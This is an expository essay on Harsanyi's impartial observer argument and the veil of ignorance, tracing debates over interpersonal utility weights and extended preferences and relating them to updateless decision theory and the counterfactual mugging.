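# Harsanyi's impartial observer argument and the updateless veil of ignorance

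## The impartial observer and the updateless agent

The impartial observer argument, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1953, is used in welfare economics and moral philosophy to argue for ranking societies by the average utility of their members. Harsanyi imagined an *impartial observer* who compares states of a society as if equally likely to be any person in it. John Rawls later popularized the idea of choosing without knowing which party one is, under the name *veil of ignorance*, but drew a different conclusion from it. Since 2009 some decision theorists have used a similar device in studying *updateless agents*, which act on the plan they would have chosen before learning their circumstances. A few of them have asked whether such an agent has a reason of its own to do what Harsanyi's observer would do.

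A small example has most of the problem's structure. Two farmers, Ada and Ben, are about to draw lots for two plots on one stream. Whoever gets the upper plot controls the water. If that farmer keeps all of it, the upper plot yields 10 tonnes of grain and the lower plot yields nothing. If that farmer shares it, the upper plot yields 7 tonnes and the lower plot 5. The farmers must agree on a rule before the draw. Each has an even chance of getting either plot, so each expects an average of 5 tonnes if the rule is to keep the water and 6 if the rule is to share it. Both vote to share. Ada then draws the upper plot. If she shares, she now gets 3 tonnes less than if she kept the water, and she receives nothing in return.

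Harsanyi's observer is in roughly the same position as the farmers before they drew lots. The observer has what Harsanyi, quoted in *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, calls an "equal probability of being put in the place of any individual". But no one draws lots to decide who will be whom in a society. Suppose Ada had owned the upper plot all her life, and a neighbour merely asked her to imagine that it had been assigned by lot. It would then be much less clear that she owed Ben any water.

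### Utilities and weights

Counting in tonnes was a shortcut. If Ada will lose her farm on any harvest under 8 tonnes, she should prefer the rule that gives her an even chance of 10 to the rule that gives her 7 or 5 and ruins her either way. What matters for choice under risk is how she ranks lotteries, that is, chances of various outcomes. The standard way to put numbers on such a ranking comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who worked it out in the 1940s. Their theorem needs four conditions:

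- The person can compare any two lotteries.
- The person's preferences do not run in circles.
- No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it could not be offset by other outcomes.
- Mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, does not reverse the person's preference between them.

Given these, we can assign each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value, meaning the average of its outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities. These numbers are called *von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities*.

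To find them, give Ada's worst outcome (no harvest) the number 0 and her best (10 tonnes) the number 1. Then look for the chance of 10 tonnes, with no harvest otherwise, that she would accept as an even swap for a certain 7 tonnes. If that chance is 0.8, then 7 tonnes has a utility of 0.8. The 0 and the 1 were free choices, though. Any other scale

$$u' = a\,u + b, \qquad a > 0$$

ranks every lottery the same way, because multiplying all the expected values by one positive number and adding one constant never changes which of them is larger. Celsius and Fahrenheit stand in the same relation. Ada's preferences do settle how big one of her steps is next to another: on every permissible scale, going from nothing to 7 tonnes is worth four times as much to her as going from 7 to 10. They settle nothing about how big a step of hers is next to a step of Ben's.

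That becomes a problem as soon as anyone adds the utilities of different people. A *weighted sum* multiplies each party's utility by a number, that party's *weight*, and adds up the results:

$$U(x) = w_1u_1(x) + w_2u_2(x) + \dots + w_nu_n(x)$$

When every weight equals $1/n$, the weighted sum is the plain average. If all the parties agree to maximise one such sum, that sum is their *compromise utility function*.

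In the farmers example, after the draw has put Ada upstream, if each farmer's utility equals their tonnes of grain and both weights are 1, keeping scores 10 and sharing scores 12. If Ada's utility is instead measured in units half the size, all her numbers double. Keeping then scores 20 and sharing scores 14 + 5 = 19, so the ranking flips even though Ada's preferences haven't changed. Shifting her zero point, say by adding 100 to all her numbers, would not affect the ranking, because both totals would rise by 100. Choosing a unit for someone's utility therefore amounts to choosing a weight. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld (2017) accordingly describes the proposal to drop the weights and rely on comparisons between people as "passing the buck from assigning weights to choosing the scale".

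The farmers did not face this difficulty before the draw, because each was averaging only their own utility function over two plots they might get.

### The counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) introduced a starker case similar to Ada's situation after the draw. Omega, an imaginary being that is perfectly honest and can predict what anyone would do, appears and says it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks for 100 dollars. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given 10,000 dollars, but only to someone who would pay the 100 on tails. Omega will never come back, and paying brings no benefit in the world where the coin landed tails.

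A *policy* is a plan that says what to do after each possible observation. Two policies matter here, paying when asked and refusing when asked. An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before it takes in any observation, and by a prior that gives each side of the coin one half, the paying policy is worth

$$0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 4{,}950$$

dollars, against 0 for refusing. An agent that has taken in the news about the coin does a different sum. Heads now has probability zero, so paying is worth −100 and refusing is still worth 0.

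A contract would remove the conflict. Nesov considers one under which the agent owes a third party 1,000 dollars if it refuses Omega, but rules it out because the agent first hears of the game after losing the toss. The two best-known decision theories are causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they bring about, and evidential decision theory, which ranks them by what they are evidence for. LessWrong's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that, without a contract, an agent following either theory refuses Omega after losing the toss, even though it would have seen the value of agreeing if Omega had asked beforehand.

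Wei Dai responded by leaving out the updating. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's post to March 2009 and Dai's to August 2009. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) treats the agent as a program that receives a string of memories and sense data and returns an output. For each possible output, the program works out how all the worlds it cares about would run, including any world in which a predictor is calculating what the program would do. Every world keeps its initial weight. In the mugging, an output of "pay" costs the agent 100 dollars in one world and probably gains it 10,000 in the other, so the program pays.

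This does not disrupt ordinary learning. When an observation rules out a world, what the program does in response usually makes no difference in that world, so the world drops out of the comparison. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones. A program that scores points for accurate forecasts of each draw ends up forecasting the share of the remaining balls that are red, just as an agent that updates would. The two kinds of agent act differently only where an act in one world affects what happens in another.

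In a later version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the procedure. For every mapping $f$ from inputs to outputs, the agent calculates

$$EU(f) = \sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E),$$

where $E$ runs over the ways the worlds might unfold, $M(f,E)$ is how probable the agent takes $E$ to be if it follows $f$, and $U(E)$ is the utility of $E$. It picks the mapping $f^*$ with the highest total. When an input $X$ arrives, the agent looks up $f^*(X)$ and does that. The farmers did much the same when they settled on one rule for whoever got the upper plot.

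The expected gain of 4,950 dollars from paying Omega depends on the prior. A commenter under Nesov's post imagined another being, No-mega, who gives 10,000 dollars to people who would have refused Omega. Let $p$ be the prior chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. Paying is then worth $4{,}950(1-p)$ and refusing is worth $10{,}000p$, so paying is the better policy only if $p$ is below about a third.

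Not everyone accepts that one should pay even when the prior favours it. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) defines *updatelessness* as choosing the act one would have wanted to commit to before learning what one now knows. It concedes that this is, to a first approximation, doing something bad by one's current lights. *Coherent Care* defends updateless decision theory against people who do not see its appeal, but does not call it the perfect theory.

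### Why the two ideas met

In both the farmers' draw and the coin toss, a chooser who knows less endorses an act that the same chooser has a reason to avoid after learning more. Before the draw, sharing gives each farmer 1 tonne more on average than keeping, but afterwards the upper farmer loses 3 tonnes by sharing. Paying is better than refusing by 4,950 dollars on average before the toss, though it costs 100 dollars after tails. If Ada is updateless, she opens the gate without anyone having to enforce the rule.

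This bears on the old complaint against the veil of ignorance that Ada knows who she is and need not care what she would have chosen if she did not. An updateless agent cannot dismiss the observer on that ground alone, because it already acts on what it would have chosen with less information. Oesterheld makes this connection when discussing whether to give everyone's utility function equal weight, and says updatelessness lends the veil argument "some additional appeal" because it asks for decisions from a similar perspective. Stuart Armstrong makes the connection more vividly in *Acausal trade* (2017), where he imagines disembodied souls, one for each utility function, negotiating before the universe begins and before any agent exists. He immediately faces a question about weights, because equal weights look odd for an agent that had almost no chance of existing.

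The fit is not exact, however. In the mugging, a single agent pays on tails and collects on heads, and it values dollars the same way throughout. Harsanyi's observer has some chance of being each of several people, who may want different things. An updateless agent is in the observer's position only if its prior leaves open which of those people it would be and, on some versions of the veil, what it would value. Dietrich and Jabarian point out that uncertainty about what is valuable has the same formal structure as uncertainty about one's identity behind the veil. *Geometric UDT* discusses a practical case of uncertainty about values, an AI that must learn human values but, if it is updateless, must follow a policy that was best before it learned them.

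Agents who know who they are can also have reason to compromise, because of how other agents reason. In a game that Oesterheld adapts from Douglas Hofstadter, twenty people who cannot communicate each send in a letter, C or D. Sending C gives each of the other nineteen 2 dollars, and sending D gives the sender 5. Whatever the others do, a player does better by sending D, yet each gets 5 dollars if everyone sends D and 38 if everyone sends C. If the twenty are *correlated choosers*, agents who reason so alike that one's decision is evidence of, or settles, what the others decide, then each is in effect choosing between 5 dollars and 38. Oesterheld extends this reasoning to agents so far apart in a very large universe that they can never interact. If an agent here gives some weight to what distant agents value, that is evidence that distant agents who think like it are doing the same for its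 values, and all of them can gain, much as they would from trade. Oesterheld concludes that they should all maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions. This idea is now called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, and CLR's *Overview*, a page of the Center on Long-Term Risk, lists the work on it under that name. A causal decision theorist would reject the argument, since sending C does not cause anyone else to send C.

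The veil and the correlation can also be combined. *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance* (Gustafsson and Mogensen, 2025) considers parties behind a veil who judge a decision by the news it would give them.

### Two questions and six choices

Does a standpoint of less knowledge give an agent a reason to compromise with parties whose interests or values differ from its own, and if so, what weights follow? An argument could show that the agent has a reason to compromise without settling the weights. As Oesterheld notes, a sum that gives all the weight to the agent's own utility function is still a weighted sum, so agreeing to maximise "some weighted sum" commits an agent to very little.

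Deriving a definite act from the idea of a veil requires six choices, and changing any of them can change the act.

1. What does the chooser not know? Ada and Ben did not know their plots, but they knew they would want grain.
2. How likely is the chooser to be each party? Lots gave the farmers one half each. Where there were no lots, the number has to come from somewhere else.
3. On what common scale do the parties' utilities go? Doubling Ada's numbers was enough to reverse the verdict on the water.
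4. What attitude should the chooser take to the risk of who it turns out to be? One chooser might go by the average harvest, while another might worry mainly about ending up on the lower plot with nothing.
5. Which policy comes out best, given the answers so far?
6. Should the agent keep to that policy afterwards, when Ada has the upper plot and her hand is on the gate?

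## Harsanyi's derivation of the average

Harsanyi settled the first four of these choices by assumption, and the average then follows in a few lines of algebra. He published the idea in 1953, but did not make the assumptions precise and state it as a theorem until 1977.

### From a paragraph to a theorem

The economist William Vickrey had the idea first. Vickrey (1945), in *Measuring Marginal Utility By Reactions To Risk*, proposed to measure what an extra dollar is worth to people by watching how they choose between risks. In one paragraph, on the distribution of income, he imagined someone choosing which of several economies to join, who will then have "an equal chance of landing in the shoes of each member of it". Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, quotes the line while reconstructing the whole argument premise by premise. In 1960 Vickrey returned to the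 idea, this time with an immigrant who compares communities without knowing what income they will earn in any of them.

Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, made the argument independently, in two pages without symbols. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, note that it was his first publication. Harsanyi wanted to know what makes a judgement about incomes a moral one. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, illustrate this with a poor person who, when asked how a society should distribute income, recommends heavily favouring the poor. An observer cannot tell whether this person has set self-interest aside. But if the person does not know how rich they are, or anything else about themselves that might sway them, nothing is left to bias them. Harsanyi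 counted someone as suitably ignorant if they had an equal chance of getting each position in the society, from the first to the last.

In 1953 Harsanyi did not say clearly what counted as a position. It could have meant a place on the income ladder, as it had for Vickrey. He specified in a footnote to a longer 1955 paper that the observer must have an equal chance of taking over each person's "subjective attitudes and tastes" along with their economic conditions. An observer who imagines being a fisherman must judge the fisherman's life by the fisherman's tastes. Harsanyi made this a formal premise in his 1977 book. Rawls had by then published his own veil of ignorance, which hides even more, and Mongin and Pivato think it may have influenced Harsanyi, though he and Rawls continued to disagree. Even after the book, Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980) remarked in *On John Harsanyi's Defences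 of Utilitarianism* that readers still did not agree, after a quarter of a century, on exactly what Harsanyi's models were.

### Whose tastes the observer has

Vickrey's observer keeps their own tastes and does not know which income they will get. Ada and Ben were in that position before the draw, when each applied their own liking for grain to both plots. If a society's incomes are $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the observer's vNM utility function is $v$, joining that society is worth

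$$\frac{1}{n}v(x_1) + \dots + \frac{1}{n}v(x_n).$$

Every term in this expression uses the observer's own utility function. The members must all share that function for the expression to equal the average of the utilities they would report themselves.

In one society of two people, both earn 49,000 dollars. In another, one person earns 9,000 and the other 100,000. An observer who is indifferent to risk can use income in thousands as a utility scale, and gets an average of 49 for the equal society and 54.5 for the unequal one. A more cautious observer, whose utility is the square root of income in thousands, gets 7 for the equal society and (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5 for the unequal one. Both observers satisfy all the vNM conditions and neither knows which income they would get, yet they rank the societies in opposite orders.

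Vickrey's argument therefore gives a single ranking of societies only if everyone has the same attitude to risk. Mongin's formal version assumes that all individuals have identical vNM preferences. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik had already objected to this assumption in 1968, and Mongin agrees that it is hard to accept. People differ in how much risk they will take, and there seems to be no reason why they should not.

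The same assumption hid a second problem, which is whose tastes the observer should use. Economists usually suppose that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. If everyone has the same utility function of that kind, dividing a fixed amount of money equally gives the highest total utility, whatever the exact function is. The choice of tastes therefore matters only when people's tastes differ. Suppose one society spends its surplus on opera houses and another on football grounds. An observer who still loves opera behind the veil will lean towards the first society, however little they know about their future income. Mongin doubts that such an observer is impartial enough to make a moral judgement, since an impartial observer should count their own interests no more and no less than anyone else's. Harsanyi's observer instead has some chance of being the opera lover and some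 chance of being the football fan, and would have the tastes of whichever person they became.

### The premises

To state this precisely, Harsanyi needed preferences about being someone. An *extended preference* compares living in social state $x$ as person $j$, written $(x, j)$, with living in state $y$ as person $k$, written $(y, k)$. Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and other economists had already discussed comparisons like these in the 1960s and 1970s. An observer with extended preferences can judge, for example, whether it is better to be rich with expensive tastes or poorer with modest ones. The observer must understand other people but needs no special kindness towards them, because having some chance of living Bob's life is reason enough to care about it.

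Mongin treats every member of the society as a possible observer and gives each three rankings. Their actual preferences rank social states by what they want. Their extended preferences rank the pairs and lotteries over them. Their moral preferences rank social states impartially. So Ada can morally prefer sharing the water and actually prefer keeping it without contradicting herself. Harsanyi drew a similar distinction in 1955 between "ethical" and "subjective" preferences.

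Write $L_x$ for the lottery that gives a chance of $1/n$ to each of the pairs $(x,1), \dots, (x,n)$. It stands for living in state $x$ with an equal chance of being anyone there. Mongin's four premises are then:

- Everyone's extended preferences satisfy the vNM conditions.
- By the *equal-chance assumption*, a person morally prefers $x$ to $y$ exactly when their extended preferences rank $L_x$ above $L_y$.
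- By the *principle of acceptance*, which Mongin calls "Consideration of Others", everyone's extended preferences rank $(x, j)$ against $(y, j)$ just as $j$ actually ranks $x$ against $y$.
- Everyone has the same extended preferences.

The vNM premise is stronger than the argument needs. It requires the observer to rank every possible lottery over lives, such as a one-third chance of being Ada in a drought and a two-thirds chance of being Ben in a flood. Edi Karni and John Weymark later showed that the proof needs only a smaller set of lotteries.

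The equal-chance assumption supplies the probability $1/n$ and equates a moral judgement with a choice behind the veil. Someone who thought morality was about rights or promises could accept all the decision theory and still reject the assumption.

Harsanyi also called the principle of acceptance "consumer's sovereignty". Under this principle, the observer can't overrule people's preferences about their own lives. If Bob would rather smoke than live longer, the observer must rank smoking above living longer when imagining being Bob. Harsanyi was willing to add some qualifications. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that nothing like this principle appears in the 1953 paper, that the 1955 footnote only hints at it, and that many later presentations leave it unstated. The principle applies only to comparisons between alternatives for the same person, so it doesn't help the observer compare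 a life as Ann with a life as Bob.

Mongin added the last premise. Harsanyi's formal exposition can suggest that the other three are enough, but the proof shows that they are not. Whether different people's extended preferences would agree is disputed.

### The proof

Pick any member of the society and call them person 1. By the vNM premise there is a utility function $v$ over pairs such that person 1 ranks lotteries by their expected value. The lottery $L_x$ has $n$ equally likely outcomes, so its expected value is

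$$v(L_x) = \frac{1}{n}v(x,1) + \dots + \frac{1}{n}v(x,n).$$

All the adding up in the theorem comes from this line. The sum is an ordinary expected value, like the farmers' average of 6 tonnes, with the different people as different outcomes of a lottery. We have reached it without assuming that one person's welfare can be added to another's.

For a fixed person $j$, the principle of acceptance implies that $v(x,j)$ is larger than $v(y,j)$ exactly when $j$ prefers $x$ to $y$. As a function of the state $x$, $v(x,j)$ is therefore a utility function for $j$, and we can rename it $u_j(x)$. Without acceptance, these terms would reflect only what person 1 thinks of living as each of the others, and might have little to do with what the others want.

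By the equal-chance assumption, person 1 morally prefers $x$ to $y$ exactly when $v(L_x)$ is larger than $v(L_y)$. Writing $w(x)$ for $v(L_x)$ gives

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u_j(x).$$

This is still only one person's moral ranking. The last premise extends it to everyone: if all the members have the same extended preferences, then the same $v$ represents them all, and so the same $w$ gives everyone's moral ranking. If we drop that premise, each observer $i$ has an average of their own,

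$$w_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u_{ij}(x),$$

where $u_{ij}$ is the utility function that observer $i$ uses for person $j$. Mongin calls this the "Many Impartial Observers" theorem. Two such observers can agree completely about what Ann wants and what Bob wants, and still disagree about whether a gain to Ann makes up for a loss to Bob.

For a fixed population, ranking states by average utility gives the same order as ranking them by total utility, since every total is divided by the same $n$. Vickrey had the total in mind and Harsanyi the average. The two rankings can differ only when the number of people can vary.

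Mongin and Pivato present the theorem with a single observer, so they don't need the premise that observers agree. They also allow social policies to be risky. Building a dam, for example, might water a valley or flood it. If each individual has vNM preferences over such policies, and the observer adopts those preferences when imagining being that individual, the average ranks risky policies as well as sure outcomes. In Mongin's simpler version, only the observers' extended preferences have to satisfy the vNM conditions, and the formula ranks only sure outcomes.

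Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, write out the observer's ranking before anyone has fixed the chances of being each person:

$$V(z,\ell) = \sum_{i} z_i\,U_i(\ell).$$

Here $\ell$ is the policy, $U_i(\ell)$ is its expected utility for person $i$, and $z_i$ is the observer's chance of being person $i$. Setting every $z_i$ to $1/n$ gives Harsanyi's average. In this argument, a person's weight is the observer's chance of being that person, so an observer with a 70 percent chance of being Ann and a 30 percent chance of being Bob would give them weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

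### Ann, Bob and the fruit

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the argument with two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas most and coconuts least. Ann is about to receive an apple and Bob a strawberry, and the question is how good the observer should think this outcome is.

They use letters for the utilities, but numbers are easier to follow. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a scale built like Ada's, with a coconut at 0 and a banana at 1. An apple is worth 0.8 to Ann, and a strawberry is worth 0.6 to Bob.

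By the principle of acceptance, the observer must treat an apple received as Ann as equal to an 80 percent chance of a banana received as Ann and a 20 percent chance of a coconut received as Ann. The observer has a scale too, which also runs from a coconut at 0 to a banana at 1. But fruit received as Ann need not fall at the ends of the observer's scale, because the observer might, for instance, enjoy bananas a little less with Ann's tastes. Suppose the observer places the fruit like this:

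| | Coconut | Banana | Fruit actually received |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Ann | 0.1 | 0.9 | Apple: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 |
| As Bob | 0.3 | 0.7 | Strawberry: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 |

With an even chance of being Ann or Bob, the observer values the allocation at

$$0.5 \times 0.74 + 0.5 \times 0.54 = 0.64.$$

In other words, the observer would swap it for a 64 percent chance of a banana with a coconut otherwise.

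The same calculation works for any other fruit. If Ann's fruit is worth $a$ on her own scale and Bob's is worth $b$ on his, the observer's value is

$$0.5\,(0.8a + 0.1) + 0.5\,(0.4b + 0.3) = 0.4a + 0.2b + 0.2.$$

The final 0.2 is the same for every allocation, so it never affects a comparison. The rest is a weighted sum in which Ann counts twice as much as Bob, even though the observer was equally likely to be either of them. The weights differ because, in the table, the gap between the worst fruit and the best is 0.8 for the observer as Ann and only 0.4 as Bob.

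This can change which allocation ranks higher. Suppose the choice is between giving Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, or giving Ann a coconut and Bob a banana. Their own scores add up to 0.8 for the first allocation and 1 for the second. But the observer gives the first 0.52 and the second 0.40, and so prefers the first.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk then remove the unequal weights by building them into the scales. Since the unit of a vNM scale is arbitrary, we can restate Ann's utilities in units that make her range twice as wide as Bob's, and a plain sum then gives the right ranking. Renaming $v(x,j)$ as $u_j(x)$ in the proof implicitly did the same, because it put everyone's utility on the observer's scale. The weights in Harsanyi's average are equal only on that scale.

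Ann's and Bob's preferences fix the 0.8 for the apple and the 0.6 for the strawberry, but neither their preferences nor the four premises fix the 0.1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7 in the table, which represent how life as Ann compares with life as Bob. The last premise requires only that all observers use the same numbers. So even with equal chances, the verdict on the farmers' water still reverses if the observer counts Ada's tonnes double.

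### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's 1955 paper also contains a different theorem, now known as the social aggregation theorem, which reaches a weighted sum without any veil. It assumes that each individual has vNM preferences over risky policies and that the social ranking of those policies satisfies the vNM conditions too. The link between them is a *Pareto condition*: if everyone is indifferent between two policies, they are equally good socially, and if someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the first is socially better. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use the fruit again to show where the sum comes from. Under one policy a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob get the apple and the strawberry or both get coconuts. Under another, the toss decides which of them gets their fruit while the other gets a coconut. Either way, each of them has an even chance of their fruit and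 an even chance of a coconut, so neither cares which policy it is, and by the Pareto condition the two are equally good. If $W$ is social utility, listing Ann's fruit first and setting two coconuts at 0, it follows that

$$W(\text{apple, strawberry}) = W(\text{apple, coconut}) + W(\text{coconut, strawberry}).$$

The first term on the right is Ann's 0.8 times her weight, and the second is Bob's 0.6 times his. If two bananas score 1, the weights must add up to 1, but 0.9 and 0.1 satisfy the premises just as well as 0.5 and 0.5. Mongin and Pivato report that Harsanyi admitted this in 1955 and expected different observers to weight people differently. He later proposed choosing everyone's units so that the weights come out equal, but they object that no assumption of the theorem justifies this. Harsanyi thought this theorem less informative about the nature of morality than the observer argument,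 but he liked its "much weaker—almost trivial—philosophical assumptions". The observer argument is meant to establish equal weights as well, which requires the veil and the equal chances.

### The gap between impartiality and utilitarianism

Mongin concludes that the theorem cannot fully derive utilitarianism from impartiality, even if one is generous about the technical assumptions. Part of the problem is that, before the proof starts, Harsanyi equates being impartial with not knowing who one is, and then equates not knowing with having an equal chance of being anyone. Mongin finds neither step logically compelling. It is also unclear who is making the judgement once the observer has given up all their own preferences. And if observers have different extended preferences, each arrives at a different average.

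Other gaps concern the utilities and the decision rule. Sen and Weymark objected that vNM utilities may not be the quantities a utilitarian wants to add. Blackorby and colleagues found that an equal chance of being anyone does not by itself produce the utilitarian rule, even for an observer who knows exactly how much utility each person gets. Rawls rejected the use of probabilities behind the veil and had his choosers judge by the worst position they might occupy. Mongin accepts the vNM conditions for the sake of argument but still thinks equal weights can't be derived. In his preferred version, the observers don't know who they are but assign their own probabilities to being each person, and the weights are generally unequal.

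## Deciding what the chooser does not know

A *thin veil* hides the chooser's circumstances but not the chooser's values, as the draw hid the farmers' plots but not their taste for grain. A *thick veil* hides the values as well. Vickrey's observer stands behind a thin veil and Harsanyi's behind a thick one.

### One stream, two veils

As long as both farmers want grain, the choice of veil hardly matters. Suppose instead that Ada cares only about grain and Ben only about trout. Before they draw lots for the plots, they must decide whether to run the stream into ditches all season, only until midsummer, or not at all. The table shows what each can expect in a year, averaged over the two plots.

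| Rule | Ada's grain | Ben's trout |
|---|---|---|
| Ditches all season | 6 tonnes | 0 |
| Ditches until midsummer | 5 tonnes | 30 |
| No ditches | 2 tonnes | 40 |

Behind the thin veil, Ada doesn't know whether she will be upstream, but she knows that trout are no use to her. She ranks the rules in the order the table lists them, and Ben ranks them in reverse. Hiding who gets which plot doesn't bring them closer to agreement, because their disagreement isn't about the plots.

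Behind the thick veil, the chooser does not know whether they will want grain or trout. Suppose each farmer's utility rises in proportion to the harvest or the catch, and the chooser scores each farmer's worst rule 0 and best rule 1. The rule allowing ditches until midsummer then scores 0.75 for both Ada and Ben. With an even chance of being either farmer, the chooser values the midsummer rule at 0.75 and each of the others at 0.5, and so picks the midsummer rule, although neither farmer would have put it first.

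So we need the thick veil if we want to justify a compromise between people who value different things. But the thick veil requires a judgment about how being Ada with 5 tonnes compares with being Ben with 30 trout, and it is not obvious whose judgment that is.

### Whose preferences rank the options?

Harsanyi has the observer rank the options by extended preferences, which compare living in one state as one person with living in another state as someone else. Mongin points out that the difficulty of these comparisons depends on what we count as a person's position. If a position is only an income, most people can say which of two they would rather have, but if it includes all of the person's attitudes, the observer must compare whole outlooks.

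Amartya Sen gave an example with a devout Muslim and a devout Hindu, and two states, one where a person eats pork and one where they eat beef. A Muslim observer who imagined changing places with the Hindu, but kept their own religion, would still find pork the worse meal. If the observer takes on the eater's convictions too, the principle of acceptance implies that beef is better than pork as the Muslim, and pork is better than beef as the Hindu. It does not settle whether it is worse to eat pork as a believing Muslim or beef as a believing Hindu. Each man's ordinary preferences cover only his own life, so they don't settle it either.

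The economist Jerome Rothenberg objected in 1961 that an observer who succeeded in imagining their way into each man's mind would no longer be the one judging. The observer would have to become a believing Hindu to judge the beef and a believing Muslim to judge the pork, and it is hard to see who would then be left to compare the two.

It is also unclear what the observer is supposed to imagine. Ada and Ben are different people, so there is no possible world in which Ada is Ben. Adler, in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, sees this as a serious problem for the idea that Ada could prefer such a world. He instead treats her ranking as a judgement about which of the two is better off.

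Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think that this defeats the purpose of extended preferences. A judgement that Ben is better off is not a preference, so it cannot help anyone who wants to derive welfare comparisons from preferences alone. They also discuss a proposal by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, in which amnesia has made Ada forget who she is. We can then ask whether she would rather learn that she is Ada and will harvest 5 tonnes, or that she is Ben and will catch 30 trout. Voorhoeve worried that nobody with Ada's preferences could turn out to be Ben if people cannot survive a complete change of psychology. Greaves and Lederman doubt that personal identity is so fragile. They add that someone can have preferences without knowing what they are, so Ada's preferences need not reveal to her who she is.

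They also don't think the amnesia is needed. A sick woman can prefer to be well while knowing that she will stay sick, and Ada can prefer Ben's life to hers while knowing that she is Ada. In their model, people have preferences over *centred worlds*, each a possible world paired with one individual in it. Ada can rank a world centred on Ben above one centred on herself, and neither has to be a world in which she is Ben.

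This seems to me a good answer to the puzzle about coherence.

But it makes Ada's ranking of Ben's life another of her own preferences, based on her values. Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to have the same extended preferences, and so far there is no reason to expect Ada and Ben to share theirs.

### Harsanyi's causal account

Harsanyi thought psychology supplied the reason. When we write $(x, j)$ for living in state $x$ as person $j$, $j$ could stand for a particular person, for features of that person's preferences such as their caution about risk, or for whatever caused those preferences. Mongin argues that Harsanyi meant the causes. On this reading, the observer asks, "Would I rather be in state $x$ under the influences that shaped Ann's preferences, or in state $y$ under the influences that shaped Bob's?"

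On this account, the observer does not have to enter Ann's mind, because a good enough psychologist could work out what anyone would want after a given upbringing. This also avoids Rothenberg's objection, since the observer remains the same person throughout and only makes deductions.

In 1977 Harsanyi wrote the observer's utility function as $v_i(x, R_j)$. This is the utility that observer $i$ would assign to the objective position $x$ if $i$'s preferences had the same causes, $R_j$, as person $j$'s. Because the laws of psychology are the same for everyone, he concluded that this function "must be the same for all individuals". He conceded that nobody yet knew enough psychology to write it down. But if the function is the same for everyone, any disagreement between observers would be due to ignorance, which better science could remove.

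Suppose one person would rather have an adventurous life and a taste for adventure, and another would rather have a quiet life and a taste for quiet. Harsanyi would reply that the options are not fully described until they include the causes of each taste, and that both people should then rank them in the same order. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm similarly proposed moving whatever makes two people's preferences differ into the description of what they are choosing between, so that the difference will disappear.

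### Causes, predictions and preferences

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that the difference does not disappear. One of his examples concerns someone whose liking for comfort over excitement grows with age. If $c$ is the amount of comfort, $e$ the amount of excitement and $t$ the person's age, their preferences might be

$$U(c,e;t) = \frac{t}{100}\log c + \left(1-\frac{t}{100}\right)\log e.$$

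The semicolon separates what the person has preferences about from what causes those preferences. Take 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement. With natural logarithms, $U$ is 3.89 at age 50 and 4.01 at age 80. It is tempting to conclude that this person would rather be 80. But we can multiply the whole function by $100/t$ to get

$$V(c,e;t) = \log c + \left(\frac{100}{t}-1\right)\log e.$$

At any given age, $V$ ranks every combination of comfort and excitement as $U$ does, so it describes the same preferences with the same cause. But $V$ falls from 7.78 at age 50 to 5.02 at age 80. Neither function represents the person's attitude to growing old.

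In Harsanyi's function, $R_j$ has the same role as age does here. For each set of causes, the function gives the ranking that those causes would produce. It is universal only in that it lists every such ranking, and it doesn't follow that anyone prefers one set of causes to another.

Broome uses himself as a counterexample to the claim that everyone has the same extended preferences. He prefers being an academic, with an academic's values and pay, to being a financial adviser, with an adviser's values and pay, because an academic has some chance of adding to knowledge. He cares about that chance now but knows he would not if he were an adviser, and he expects an adviser to rank the two lives the other way round. So even when the descriptions of the options include the causes of a preference, the chooser's ranking still depends on the causes that have already shaped the chooser.

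A defender of Harsanyi could say that utility here measures something real, namely how satisfied a person is, so we are not free to multiply it by $100/t$. Mongin considers this version and raises a different objection. He grants, for the sake of argument, that every observer could predict whether state $x$ would satisfy Ann's preferences more than state $y$ would satisfy Bob's, so they would all make the same prediction. But an observer who accepts that Ann would be more satisfied can still prefer to be Bob, because the prediction does not determine the observer's own preference.

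Mongin illustrates this with an altered version of La Fontaine's fable about a rich, worried Banker and a poor, lighthearted Shoemaker. In his version, the Banker would prefer to be poor and lighthearted, while the Shoemaker would prefer to be rich and worried. Both fully understand what each life is like, including what it is like to have the other's temperament. Learning more psychology would not bring them to agree, because neither is mistaken about psychology. It might allow everyone to predict that each will envy the other, but their preferences would still be opposed.

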